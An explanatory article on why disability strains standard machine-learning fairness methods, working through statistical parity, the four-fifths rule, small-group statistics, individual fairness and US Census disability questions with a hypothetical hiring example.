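# Why disability is harder to handle than age, gender or race in machine-learning fairness analysis

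## What a fairness analysis needs to know about people, and what disability is

In machine learning, fairness analysis means checking whether a model treats some groups of people worse than others. A model here is a program that has learned from past examples to predict something about a person, such as whether an applicant will do a job well or a borrower will repay a loan. Employers, banks and colleges use these predictions when they decide whom to interview, lend to or admit. Many countries forbid them to discriminate on grounds such as race, sex, age or disability, which are called protected attributes.

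Papers on fairness methods usually use race or gender as their example. Disability is on the same legal lists of protected attributes, but some researchers argue that the methods are poorly suited to it. Their argument depends on how the methods use a protected attribute and on what disability is.

### How the comparison works

An auditor starts with a table that has one row per person. Each row holds the model's inputs, its decision and, if known, what happened to the person afterwards. The auditor adds a column for the protected attribute, splits the rows by that column, computes the same statistic for each group and compares the results. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes the usual routine as picking a metric, computing it as a single number and comparing that number with a fixed threshold.

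Suppose a college has records of 300 past trainees, 200 men and 100 women, and runs a model over them to see whom it would have recommended for a place. The model recommends 60 of the men (30%) and 21 of the women (21%). Group fairness is a requirement that a statistic of this sort be about equal across groups. Its simplest form is statistical parity, which some authors call demographic parity. Write Ŷ = 1 for a favourable decision, A = 0 for the women and A = 1 for the men. The condition, as *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) sets it out in slightly different notation, is

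$$|P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1)| \leq \varepsilon$$

where P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) is the share of women who get the favourable decision and ε is the gap the auditor will tolerate. In the example the gap is 9 percentage points.

The selection-rate ratio uses the same two shares and divides one by the other:

$$\frac{P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0)}{P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1)} \geq 0.8$$

Here the ratio is 0.21 / 0.30 = 0.7, which is below the threshold of 0.8, so the model fails. That threshold, the "four-fifths rule", comes from the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal bodies adopted jointly in 1978. Under the guidelines, enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. This is a rule of thumb: a smaller difference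 can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers. The guidelines cover race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, and expressly exclude employers' duties on age and disability, so an auditor who applies the rule to disabled applicants is using a threshold that regulators wrote for other groups. The EEOC now plans to rescind its own version of the guidelines. The National Law Review reported a projected final action in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. According to the EEOC's summary of the plan, other agencies may continue to use the guidelines.

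Statistical parity ignores whether the decisions were right. Equalised odds brings that in. Let Y = 1 stand for a trainee who went on to complete the course and Y = 0 for one who dropped out. The auditor then computes

$$|P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0, Y=y) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1, Y=y)|$$

twice, once for y = 1 and once for y = 0, and wants both differences close to zero. Say that 100 of the men and 50 of the women completed the course. The model recommended 50 of those men and 20 of those women, which is 50% against 40%. Among the people who dropped out it recommended 10 of 100 men and 1 of 50 women, 10% against 2%. So it overlooks capable women more often than capable men, and it also gives more men a place they will not make use of. Journalists at ProPublica made a comparison of this kind in 2016 for COMPAS, a model that American courts use to predict reoffending, and found that it wrongly rated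 Black defendants as high risk more often than white ones.

A group statistic can look fine while individuals get absurd treatment. A college could take the best-qualified 30% of men and a random 30% of women, and it would satisfy statistical parity exactly. Dwork and colleagues made this objection in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) and proposed individual fairness instead: people who are similar for the task at hand should get similar outcomes. The survey *Modeling Techniques for Machine Learning Fairness* (2021) writes the requirement for any two people a and b as

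$$D(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) \leq d(x_a, x_b)$$

Here d measures how far apart the two people are in the features that matter for the task, and D measures how far apart their predictions are. The formula contains no protected attribute. The difficulty now lies in defining d, because someone has to decide which features make two people similar and whether those features mean the same thing for both of them.

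Another option, called fairness through unawareness, is to leave the protected attribute out of the data and the decision. Binns and Kirkham, in *How Could Equality and Data Protection Law Shape AI Fairness* (2021), call this typically ineffective because the model uses other features, called proxies, that correlate with the attribute. Leaving the attribute out also prevents an auditor from computing any of the group statistics above.

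### What the method assumes about the attribute

Every group formula contains the letter A, and little in the mathematics depends on what A stands for. Wang (2025), in *Identities are not Interchangeable*, finds the same stock phrase again and again in technical papers: "A represents the protected attribute (e.g., race or gender)". The choice of attribute is left open, as if any would do. For the comparison to tell an auditor anything, though, A needs certain properties:

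- It has few categories, often just two.
- A person's category stays the same between the day someone records it and the day of the decision.
- The auditor knows each person's category.
- Each category holds enough people for its statistic to be reliable.
- The attribute does not affect how the inputs came about, so that a given score or employment record means the same whoever it belongs to.

Researchers know these are simplifications. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) uses a single binary attribute, lists this as a limitation, and leaves the case of several groups to future work. Attributes also differ in stability. In Wang's comparison, age changes predictably, gender changes unpredictably, and race usually stays fixed but depends on context.

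When analysts don't know which group someone belongs to, they sometimes estimate it. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) describes a method that counts each person fractionally towards every group. Someone with an estimated 70% probability of belonging to one group and 30% of belonging to another adds 0.7 of a person to the first group's statistic and 0.3 to the second's. The method needs some feature that predicts membership reasonably well. Searching for a feature that predicts disability would mean guessing at health information that people may have chosen to withhold.

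A fairness analysis needs enough people in each group, because in a very small group one person's result can decide whether the model passes. Suppose the comparison group has a selection rate of 30% and the smaller group has five people. If the model selects one of the five, the ratio of selection rates is 0.67 and the model fails the four-fifths rule. If it selects two, the ratio is 1.33 and it passes. Ferrara shows that standard metrics often flag violations in small groups that are essentially noise, while rigid thresholds miss real disparities in large groups, and proposes statistical tests that adapt to group size. These tests also define a "no-power zone", where there are too few data to reject the hypothesis that the model is fair, so a small group in that zone is left without a finding either way.

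The assumption about inputs gets the least attention, because the formulas take the inputs as given. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* acknowledges that the metrics it studies can miss unfairness caused by mismeasured features or labels. For example, one applicant may have a two-year gap in their employment history because they couldn't find work, and another because they had an operation and a long recovery, but the gap looks the same in the model's data.

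### Accounts of disability

Two accounts of disability have competed for decades. On the medical account, disability is a condition of a person's body or mind, such as a disease, an injury or a difference present from birth, which doctors diagnose and, where they can, treat. Disabled activists in Britain, in particular the Union of the Physically Impaired Against Segregation, developed the social account in the 1970s. They separated impairment, the condition of body or mind, from disability, the disadvantage that society adds when it builds and organises things for people without impairments. For example, a man who cannot walk has an impairment, but on the social account the steps at the office door disable him. A ramp would remove that disability without changing his impairment. Critics within disability studies have answered that removing every barrier would not end pain and exhaustion.

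The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted by the General Assembly in 2006, draws on both. UN ESCWA's *Defining Disability* points out that the treaty has no explicit definition of disability, so readers have to rely on its preamble and Article 1. The preamble calls disability "an evolving concept" that "results from the interaction between persons with impairments and attitudinal and environmental barriers", where those barriers hinder full and equal participation in society. Under Article 1, persons with disabilities "include" those with long-term physical, mental, intellectual or sensory impairments which may hinder their participation in interaction with barriers, and the word "include" leaves the list open.

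The choice between these accounts affects how a dataset can record disability. On the medical account, a diagnosis belongs to a person, so a clerk can enter it once in a table. If disability arises between a person and a barrier, one entry per person is not enough, because the same person may be at a disadvantage in a telephone interview but not in a written test. Each entry would have to describe a person and a task together. The long-term impairment described in Article 1 is easier to record, but an auditor cannot tell from an impairment alone whether a particular system puts anyone at a disadvantage.

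Four imaginary job applicants illustrate how much disability varies. Leila was born deaf, grew up with sign language and needs an interpreter for an interview. Martin lost most of his hearing at 58; he speaks, has never learned to sign and relies on captions. A form might put him in the same category as Leila, but an interpreter would not help him. Joan has relapsing multiple sclerosis. For months at a time a colleague would notice nothing unusual about her work, but then for some weeks her vision blurs and she tires by noon, so an answer she gave about her disability in March may describe her poorly in June. Petr has mild dyslexia, which a psychologist identified only when he was 35. He reads slowly, has developed his own ways of coping, and does not think of himself as disabled.

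Large employers' forms reduce all this variety to a single question. *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias* (2025) takes its definition of disability from job listings at Meta, Google and Amazon, whose examples include dyslexia, autism, paralysis, asthma and tuberculosis. The study's profiles, built to reflect common hiring practice, allow the answers yes, no and "I do not want to answer", and yes also covers people who had a disability in the past. If Leila, Martin, Joan and Petr all answered yes, an auditor would see the same disability entry for all four.

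### Trewin's claim

Shari Trewin, then at IBM's accessibility research group, combined these points into an argument about machine learning in *AI Fairness for People with Disabilities* (2018). She argues that fairness for disabled people differs from fairness with respect to age, gender or race, mainly because disability is diverse, people adapt to it in different ways, and information about it is sensitive.

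Trewin considers diversity the greatest difference between disability and attributes such as age, gender and race. People differ along many dimensions, one person can have several disabilities, and impairments vary in intensity and often change over time, so no short list of values captures disability. This conflicts with the assumptions that an attribute has few categories and that a person's value is stable. It also undermines the assumption that each category contains enough people. Disabled people as a whole are a large group, about one in five Americans according to a US Census Bureau estimate Trewin cites, but when an auditor divides them by type and severity, a dataset may hold too few people of any one kind for a model to learn a pattern from them. Developers often treat such outlying data as noise and discard it. The usual remedy for biased data, collecting a balanced training set,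 is hard to apply when there are so many forms and degrees of disability to balance.

Adaptation covers the tools, techniques and habits people use to do a task despite a barrier, such as a screen reader, captions, or Petr's private methods for getting through a long document. These adaptations affect the data. If a model uses the time someone takes on an online test to measure skill, it will give lower scores to people who use assistive technology, especially if the test is not fully accessible. This violates the last of the listed assumptions, that an input means the same for everyone.

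Disability status is sensitive information, so an auditor may not be able to learn it. Trewin cites a field experiment by Ameri and colleagues in which job applications that disclosed a spinal cord injury or Asperger's syndrome drew 26% fewer positive responses from employers, even though neither condition was likely to affect productivity in the job. Trewin also cites a lawsuit in which students accused ACT, an American testing organisation, of illegally revealing their disabilities to colleges. People with reasons like these not to disclose a disability will often keep it to themselves, which leaves gaps and errors in the auditor's data.

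These difficulties also make each other harder to solve. An auditor who wants to respect the diversity of disability needs finer categories, but each of these contains fewer people and requires more detailed personal questions, which give respondents more reason not to answer.

Trewin's paper is a position statement that reports no experiment, and its one extended example is an imaginary job shortlist. The later *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (2024) similarly describes disability as highly diverse and dynamic, and finds that work on algorithmic fairness tends to oversimplify it. But agreement that disability is complicated does not show that it is harder to handle than other attributes. Race and gender also violate some of the same assumptions. Wang notes that standard schemes handle multiracial and non-binary people poorly, and Binns and Kirkham's objection to unawareness,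 that other features correlate with the attribute, applies to every protected attribute. Wang also sees a practical case for analysing disability with a pipeline built for race, since a rough measurement may bring more attention to the problem than a purpose-built one that is never made.

Supporting Trewin's claim therefore requires evidence both that the standard method fails disabled people and that it does better on the same kind of task when the attribute is race, gender or age. For example, the claim would gain support if proxies for disability varied much more from one disabled person to the next than proxies for race or gender vary among people of the same race or gender, because a correction that worked for Leila would then do nothing for Joan.

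## Choosing 20 of 1,000 applicants: fairness definitions applied to disability

Trewin applies the usual definitions of fairness to an imaginary vacancy with 1,000 applicants, 50 of whom are disabled. Everyone takes an online test of their knowledge of the field. A model then uses the test results, CVs and application letters to pick 20 people to interview. Five applicants use a magnifier or a screen reader, which reads text aloud, and the test is not fully accessible. Suppose some questions require dragging labels across a diagram with a mouse. These five people take much longer to answer, and the model treats slow answers as a sign of weak knowledge.

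### Leaving disability out

The simplest option is fairness through unawareness, in which the employer does not ask about disability. Trewin points out that this matches common practice. Many job seekers do not disclose a disability when they first apply, and the Americans with Disabilities Act bars employers from asking applicants about it. An employer without disability labels cannot use them to reject people, and applicants do not have to reveal a disability.

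None of this helps the five. Suppose Joan, the applicant with multiple sclerosis, is using a magnifier because her vision has blurred this month. The model has no record of her illness, but her response times are enough to lower her ranking. Proxies defeat unawareness for other attributes too, and *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives location as an example. An analyst who has labels from another source can look for the pattern with location across hundreds of people, whereas the pattern in Trewin's example involves only five.

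### One disabled applicant on the shortlist

Suppose the employer knows which 50 applicants are disabled, although in practice it often would not. Choosing 20 of the 1,000 applicants means selecting 2%. Statistical parity requires the same selection rate in each group, so the employer would choose 1 of the 50 disabled applicants and 19 of the 950 others.

Parity takes no account of who is best qualified, and Trewin objects that it cannot accommodate genuine differences between groups. If three of the 20 strongest applicants are disabled, exact parity denies two of them an interview. Equalised odds would take ability into account, but to compute it an employer has to know which applicants would do the job well, and it learns this only about the people it hires. After filling one vacancy, it may have no such information about any disabled applicant.

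The selection-rate ratio is also very coarse here, because the number of disabled people on the shortlist has to be a whole number. The ratio is 0 with none, exactly 1 with one and 2.1 with two, so no shortlist can have a moderate shortfall of disabled people.

### What chance alone would do

An auditor who finds no disabled person on the shortlist needs to know how often that would happen if disability made no difference. The simplest benchmark is a lottery that draws 20 names at random. Real selection depends on qualifications, so the lottery only stands in for a process that has no connection with disability. If a group has K members among N applicants, the chance that a draw of n names includes exactly k of them is

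$$P(X=k)=\frac{\binom{K}{k}\binom{N-K}{n-k}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

This is the hypergeometric distribution. The numerator counts the shortlists with exactly k people from the group, and the denominator counts all possible shortlists. For a shortlist with no disabled applicants, k is 0 and the formula reduces to

$$P(X=0)=\frac{\binom{950}{20}}{\binom{1000}{20}}=\frac{950}{1000}\times\frac{949}{999}\times\dots\times\frac{931}{981}\approx 0.355$$

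Each fraction is the chance that the next person drawn is not disabled, given that none of the people already drawn are disabled. So a fair lottery picks none of the 50 disabled applicants about 35% of the time, one 38% of the time, two 19% of the time and three or more 7% of the time. An auditor who applied the four-fifths rule would therefore fail more than a third of fair lotteries.

The same formula gives very different answers for other groups:

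| Group | Members among the 1,000 | Places expected | Chance that a lottery leaves out all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 500 | 10 | about 1 in 1.3 million |
| Disabled applicants | 50 | 1 | 35% |
| Screen-reader and magnifier users | 5 | 0.1 | 90% |

If the model automatically rejected every screen-reader and magnifier user, none would appear on the shortlist. But nine out of ten fair lotteries would also select none, so nobody could detect the exclusion from the shortlist alone. A shortlist without women would be close to proof that something had gone wrong. Even five women or fewer would make an auditor suspicious, because a lottery produces that result only about 2% of the time.

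A group's complete absence from the 20 people chosen out of 1,000 means little unless the group is large. A lottery would leave out a whole group less than 5% of the time only if the group had at least 138 members. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calls such thresholds "resolution limits" and calculates them for a range of rejection rates. When a model rejects half of all people, a group of ten can show a significant disadvantage if the model rejects nine of them. When it rejects 90%, a group needs at least 35 members, and at that size the model has to reject all of them. The employer in Trewin's example rejects 98%, so the group would have to be larger still.

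For small groups, they propose a Bayesian test. It starts from a prior that treats every selection rate as equally plausible, updates it with the counts, and reports a range of plausible differences between the groups' rates. If that range includes zero, the test does not find a violation. None of the five assistive-technology users got an interview, which gives a 95% range of 0.4% to 46% for their selection rate. Everyone else's rate of 2% lies inside that range. The test correctly avoids a false alarm, but it can't establish whether the five were treated fairly.

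This arithmetic would be the same for an ethnic minority with five members among the applicants. Ferrara and colleagues tested race, age and sex, using the COMPAS data and a census dataset on income, and found that combining just two attributes produced groups too small to judge. For one small group in COMPAS, applying a fixed threshold led to a finding of unfairness in roughly half of 20 random splits of the data. So small groups are a general problem. If disability is a special case, it is because auditors encounter small groups within that single attribute, before combining it with others.

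### How subgroups multiply

Suppose an employer's form asks six yes/no questions about difficulty with seeing, hearing, walking, memory, speech and using the hands. An applicant can answer in 2⁶ = 64 ways, and 63 of these include at least one yes. If each question offers four levels, from "no difficulty" to "cannot do it at all", there are 4⁶ − 1 = 4,095 combinations with some difficulty. Only 50 applicants are spread across these combinations. By comparison, the six racial categories, three age bands and two sexes in the COMPAS data make 36 groups.

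Even 4,095 combinations would not distinguish everyone an auditor needs to tell apart. For example, Leila, who signs, and Martin, who relies on captions, could give the same answers about their hearing. The form also would not show who used a magnifier for the test.

The alternative is to keep all disabled people in one group. Wang notes that dividing people into disabled and not disabled leaves nobody out, whereas dividing Americans into Black and white omits 11% of the population. But equal rates for the two groups can still hide the exclusion of some disabled people. Across 100 vacancies like Trewin's, parity gives the 5,000 disabled applicants 100 interviews and the 95,000 others 1,900, a rate of 2% for each group. If all 100 interviews went to disabled people who did not use assistive technology, their rate would be 2.2% and the rate for the 500 screen-reader and magnifier users would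 be zero, yet the ratio of the disabled rate to the non-disabled rate would still be exactly 1.

Researchers have already seen this problem with combinations of race and gender, and since 2018 some have called it fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to rig a result. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) extends the standard metrics so that an auditor can compare many groups and more than two possible decisions at once. Auditors often compare one category with all the rest instead, and the paper's experiments show that this distorts the results. The extended metrics would let an employer compare blind, deaf and dyslexic applicants directly. However, as Grazioso and colleagues acknowledge, many groups defined by a combination of traits have too few people for a reliable rate.

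One established way to keep noise in tiny groups from dominating the result is to multiply each group's disparity by its share of the population. In Trewin's example, a shortlist without women has a gap of 4 percentage points between men and women, which becomes 2 points when multiplied by women's share of one half. A shortlist without assistive-technology users has a gap of 2 points, which becomes 0.01 points when multiplied by their share of 0.5%. Excluding all five assistive-technology users therefore counts about 200 times less than excluding all women. Ferrara and colleagues also criticize this weighting because it may leave small groups unprotected even when they are treated very unfairly. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) describes a newer measure, *Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy*, which is intended to need less data.

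Wang offers a more practical answer to the "exploding subgroup" problem: use the context to decide which groups matter, rather than testing every combination. When the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced intersectionality, the idea that disadvantages can combine into something distinct, she needed to consider only Black and white men and women. An employer using an online test could likewise ask whom the test format slows down instead of checking all 4,095 combinations.

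This works if someone thinks to ask. Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown*, reviewed 73 fairness studies in health care and found that 66 divided people by demographic variables such as sex, race and age, while only ten used clinical ones, such as a particular disease. They also asked 28 patients, clinicians and developers about three AI tools at Stanford Health Care, including which groups were more likely to be harmed. They identified eleven at-risk groups through these conversations, most of them socioeconomic or clinical. An employer could use the same approach to identify screen-reader users as a group to examine, but the group would still have only five members.

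### How training treats unusual people

So far the question has been whether an auditor can detect the harm. Small numbers also make the harm more likely, because of how models learn. Training usually adjusts a model to make its average error as small as possible, and each group counts in that average according to its size:

$$R(\theta)=\sum_k \alpha_k R_k(\theta)$$

R is the average error of a model with settings θ, R_k is its error for group k, and α_k is that group's share of the data. Suppose the training data have the same mix as Trewin's applicants, so α_k is 0.005 for assistive-technology users. If a change to the model raises their error rate from 10% to 60%, that adds 0.25 percentage points to the average. If it also lowers everyone else's error rate by 0.3 points, the average falls slightly overall and training keeps the change.

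*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) calls the result representation disparity, meaning that the model is accurate overall but inaccurate for a minority. This disparity can grow. In one of the paper's simulations, two groups start with equal sizes and equally accurate predictions, but users leave a service when it makes mistakes about them, and the developer keeps retraining the model on those who remain. Small random differences build up, and after 500 rounds one group has almost no users left. Hiring could have a similar loop. An applicant who isn't interviewed has no chance to produce a record of doing the job well, so the next training set has the same gap.

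Trewin adds that even developers who do not discard unusual records as noise tend to prefer simple models, which are less likely to memorise the peculiarities of their examples but have little capacity for rare patterns. Brookings' *For some employment algorithms disability discrimination by default* gives an example from video interviews. A model might learn that successful salespeople lean forward with one arm on the table. A disabled candidate who puts people at ease in another way would get no credit for it, because the training data contained nothing like it.

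More data would help groups that an employer can identify and recruit in advance. For others, *How Could Equality and Data Protection Law Shape AI Fairness* mentions two options: letting a person override the model for unusual individuals, or sending members of a disability group to a different model that works better for them. Both options treat people differently because of their disability, which an applicant would normally have to disclose first.

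### The search for a fair similarity measure

Individual fairness seems well suited to a group as varied as disabled people because it compares people two at a time and needs neither groups nor disability labels. It requires similar applicants to have similar outcomes. Here the outcome has to be the chance of an interview, because with 20 places the applicant ranked 20th gets an interview and the one ranked 21st does not, even if a single mark separates them.

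Whether the model is fair to Joan under this rule depends on how the employer measures the distance between applicants. Suppose the test awards up to 80 marks for correct answers and up to 20 for speed. Joan gets 76 for her answers and 2 for speed, a total of 78. Tom, who can see the screen without difficulty, gets 76 and 18, a total of 94. If the distance is the difference in total marks divided by 100, Joan and Tom are 0.16 apart. The rule then allows Tom's chance of an interview to be up to 16 percentage points higher than Joan's, although the average applicant's chance is only 2%. If the employer counts only correct answers, the distance is zero and the two must have the same chance.

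The condition limits how differently the model may treat two people whom the measure places close together, but it hardly constrains how the model treats people placed far apart. A measure that exaggerates the distance between disabled applicants and everyone else therefore lets the model treat disabled applicants in almost any way.

Dwork and colleagues accepted that the similarity measure must come from outside the method. Grazioso and colleagues trace this difficulty to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who observed that the rule to treat like cases alike is empty until someone decides which similarities matter. Trewin suggests including relevant experience and test scores in the measure, but warns against using anything that disability affects, such as the time taken on a test.

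Removing the speed marks would help Joan, but it might not be enough. If a screen reader skipped the labels on a diagram, another applicant's wrong answers would also partly reflect the test's design. To correct for that, the employer would have to estimate what this person would have scored on an accessible test, and the correction could differ for each of the five. With 500 women and 500 men, an analyst can estimate how much a badly worded question lowers women's scores on average. An average for screen-reader and magnifier users would be based on five people who had trouble with different questions.

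One of the methods surveyed by Wang, Yin and colleagues compares rankings, so that the people most similar to an applicant in the input data should also be the most similar in their results. This avoids deciding how many percentage points a mark is worth, but it still takes the inputs at face value. Wang, Yin and colleagues also warn that enforcing consistency across individuals can restrict predictions for some subgroups more than for others.

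The definition is still useful in practice, because an employer that has chosen a defensible measure of similarity can search for pairs of similar applicants with very different chances of being chosen, without knowing whether either is disabled. Such a search would reveal the case of Joan and Tom.

### Pooling decisions and borrowing from other groups

Combining shortlists gives a larger sample, but the smaller the group, the more shortlists are needed. If three shortlists in a row, each from a pool like Trewin's, contained no disabled applicants, a lottery would produce that result only 4.5% of the time (0.355³). For the screen-reader and magnifier users, it would take 30 shortlists to get below 5% (0.904³⁰ ≈ 0.048), by which time 150 of them would have applied without getting an interview. If each pool included one person who used a braille display, it would take 149 shortlists. A company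 that supplies the same test to many employers could gather these numbers quickly, provided that the test and the model stayed the same and someone recorded which technology each applicant used.

Statisticians have another way to deal with small groups, which they developed for surveys that have few respondents in some districts. Small area estimation combines a group's own result with a prediction based on the other groups. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, adapt it to AI systems. In slightly simplified notation, the estimate for a group is

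$$\hat{\theta}=\gamma z+(1-\gamma)m,\qquad \gamma=\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+d}$$

Here z is the group's own result, m is the value predicted from the other groups, d is the sampling variance of z, and σ² measures how much the groups' true values differ from the model's predictions. When a group is small, d is large, so γ is close to zero and the estimate moves towards m.

For example, an employer checks how often its model wrongly ranks a capable person too low. Across all disability groups, this happens to 20% of capable people, but it happened to four of the five assistive-technology users, or 80%. The sampling variance is 0.8 × 0.2 / 5 = 0.032. If the groups' true rates typically differ by about 10 percentage points, σ² is 0.01 and γ is 0.24, so the estimate for the five is 34%. With 500 people and the same 80% result, it would be 78%. Lowering the estimate for the five is sensible if they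 were unlucky, but it hides most of the harm if the test really does shut them out.

The result depends on how similar the groups are. If their rates differ by about 30 points, σ² is 0.09 and the estimate rises to 64%, but the other groups then contribute little and the estimate is nearly as uncertain as before. Trewin argues that disabled people do differ this much. Kawano and colleagues say that the method's assumptions matter most in the smallest groups.

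The method was more accurate than using each group's results alone in tests on benchmark questions and human-graded conversations, where every true answer was known. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) likewise reports reliable estimates for groups with fewer than 25 observations, which analysts tend to drop or merge into an "other" category.

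Kawano and colleagues' method also needs a probability sample, in which everyone has a known chance of inclusion. In one experiment, they made responses that users had rejected about twice as likely to be sampled as the rest. The resulting error did not shrink as the sample grew, even though the estimates looked increasingly certain. Applicants who choose to disclose a disability are not a probability sample either.

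### Training for the worst-off

Hashimoto and colleagues offer a method that needs no group labels. Ordinary training minimises the average error over the data as they are. Their method, a form of distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the average error under the least favourable reweighting of the data, within a limit on how far the weights may move. In practice, training gives no weight to people whose error is below a cut-off and extra weight to those whose error is far above it. Members of any group that the model serves badly therefore gain weight.

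In a trial of a text-completion tool, the median satisfaction of people who had to type tweets in African-American English rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share willing to keep using the tool rose from 70% to 85%. In a simulation, accuracy for a minority of 1% stayed at 75%.

The guarantee depends on the size of the smallest group one wants to protect. For a group with share α, the paper sets the limit on reweighting at (1/α − 1)². The limit is 1 for a group that makes up half the data and 39,601 for a group of five people in 1,000. The largest reweighting possible with 1,000 people, which puts all the weight on one person, measures only 999 on the same scale. The limit therefore has no effect, and the method would train the model for whichever single applicant the model predicts worst, who might be Joan or someone whose test score the employer entered wrongly.

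A developer can choose a milder cut-off, as Hashimoto and colleagues do in their experiments, but the guarantee then no longer covers the five. They acknowledge that their approach conflicts with methods that discard outliers, and they call it unsuitable for high-stakes decisions such as loans and admissions, because the people it favours may not belong to any group known to suffer discrimination. The same concern applies to hiring. Wang, Yin and colleagues describe a later variant that is less sensitive to stray errors because it leaves groups below a certain size unprotected.

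### Constructed applicants

Trewin suggests a test suite, a collection of invented applicants who represent a wide range of disabled people. An employer could write 500 profiles of capable screen-reader users, run them through the model and count how many reach the shortlist. No applicant has to disclose a disability, and the sample can be as large as the employer likes.

Making the profiles realistic is difficult. For race or gender, a tester might change only a name or a pronoun. But if a tester adds a disability to Tom's profile without changing his response times, the model will probably treat him as before, and the test will miss the problem that affects Joan. The tester has to decide how much slower each kind of user would be and on which questions, which requires evidence from real people. A test suite also covers only the situations its designers thought of.

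Trewin therefore also recommends that developers ask early who might produce unusual data and involve disabled people in design and testing. A screen-reader user who tries the online test before the vacancy opens could find the drag-and-drop question, which no statistic on 20 interview places would reveal. The same person might not notice a problem that affects only magnifier users.

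## Survey questions and disclosure forms: who is recorded as disabled

Trewin's example vacancy had 50 disabled applicants among 1,000, and the shortlist calculations started from that number. A real employer would have to get the number from a form, so it would depend on how the form defined disability and how many disabled applicants were willing to disclose a disability.

### Two sets of questions for the same population

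The American Community Survey, the US Census Bureau's largest household survey, has included six yes/no questions on disability since 2008. They cover hearing, seeing, memory and concentration, walking or climbing stairs, washing and dressing, and living independently. Anyone who answers yes to at least one counts as disabled. In October 2023 the bureau proposed replacing these questions with a version of the Washington Group Short Set, written by a UN-backed group of national statistical agencies. By the group's own count, more than 90 countries have used the set.

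The *2022 American Community Survey Content Test Evaluation Report* (Steinweg, Young and colleagues, 2023) describes both sets of questions as measures of functional disability, meaning difficulty with basic activities. Neither set records diagnoses or whether people think of themselves as disabled.

The sets differ in their wording and in the answers they allow. The current question on hearing is "Is this person deaf or does he/she have serious difficulty hearing?" The proposed one is "Does this person have difficulty hearing, even if using a hearing aid?" Its possible answers are no difficulty, some difficulty, a lot of difficulty and "cannot do at all". The proposed set also adds a question on communication. Some members of the committee that designed the current questions also wanted graded answers, but the paper form had no room for them.

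To publish a single disability rate, statisticians have to turn the graded answers back into a yes or a no. The Washington Group recommends counting people as disabled only if they report a lot of difficulty with at least one activity or cannot do it at all. The bureau tried out this cut-off and a broader one that includes "some difficulty". Its field test ran from September to December 2022 at 120,000 addresses, a third of which received the current questions and another third the proposed ones. Young (2023), in *Census Bureau Evaluation of Proposed Changes to the ACS Disability Questions*, gives the estimated percentages of the population:

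| Difficulty | Current questions | Proposed, recommended cut-off | Proposed, broader cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 13.9 | 8.1 | 31.7 |
| Hearing | 4.0 | 1.7 | 11.7 |
| Seeing | 2.6 | 1.7 | 16.3 |
| Memory and concentration | 5.2 | 2.3 | 15.3 |
| Walking or climbing stairs | 7.4 | 4.3 | 16.0 |
| Washing and dressing | 2.5 | 1.4 | 5.7 |
| Living independently | 5.9 | 3.4 | 9.6 |

With the recommended cut-off, the estimated share of disabled people fell by about 42%. Among people aged 15 to 24, many of whom are applying to college or for their first job, the share fell by 59%, from 8.7% to 3.6%.

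The bureau also held 419 interviews to find out how people understood the questions and chose between the grades. One person over 60 could get upstairs in six minutes but not in three, and chose "some difficulty". A man with a pinched nerve that bothered him more on some days than others chose the same answer. That answer would not count either of them as disabled under the recommended cut-off.

The four applicants from the first section would also get different labels. Leila, who was born deaf, would probably count as disabled under both sets of questions. Martin would answer yes to the current question, but the proposed set would record him as not disabled if he had only some difficulty hearing with a hearing aid. Joan's answers would depend on the month in which she was asked. Petr would probably answer no to every question, because neither set asks about reading. Large employers' forms,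 however, list dyslexia as an example of a disability.

The cut-off can decide the outcome of a fairness analysis. Suppose 80 of 1,000 applicants have a lot of difficulty with some activity, 240 have some difficulty and 680 have none, which is close to the shares in the field test. An employer selects 4 of the 80, 22 of the 240 and 68 of the 680. With the recommended cut-off, the selection rate is 5% for the disabled group and 9.8% for everyone else, a ratio of 0.51. With the broader cut-off, the rates are 8.1% and 10%, and the ratio of 0.81 just passes the four-fifths rule. The proposed set has the advantage that an auditor with the graded answers can calculate both ratios.

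### Who objected, and what the bureau decided

The dispute was mostly about who would be counted as disabled. The bureau had judged the proposed questions by whether people gave the same answers in a second interview and by how often they left a question blank. The results for consistency were mixed, and blank answers were slightly more common than with the current questions, but the bureau and its partner agencies found both results acceptable. Their criteria did not include the drop in the disability rate.

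Disability organisations saw this as the main problem. According to Newsday (2024), they argued that the change would artificially reduce the number of people counted as disabled by more than 40% and limit some people's access to help with needs such as housing. They also thought the current questions missed too many people. *Comment on the Census Bureau's Proposal to Adopt a More Restrictive Disability Measure* (2023) cites an Urban Institute estimate that these questions miss 40% of non-elderly adults whose long COVID symptoms significantly limit their daily activities. The proposed set had no new questions on chronic illness or mental health.

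Objectors also complained that nobody had consulted them. Daniel Mont, a former official of the Washington Group, told NPR that disabled people had helped develop the questions, but that American advocates had probably not been involved until the last minute.

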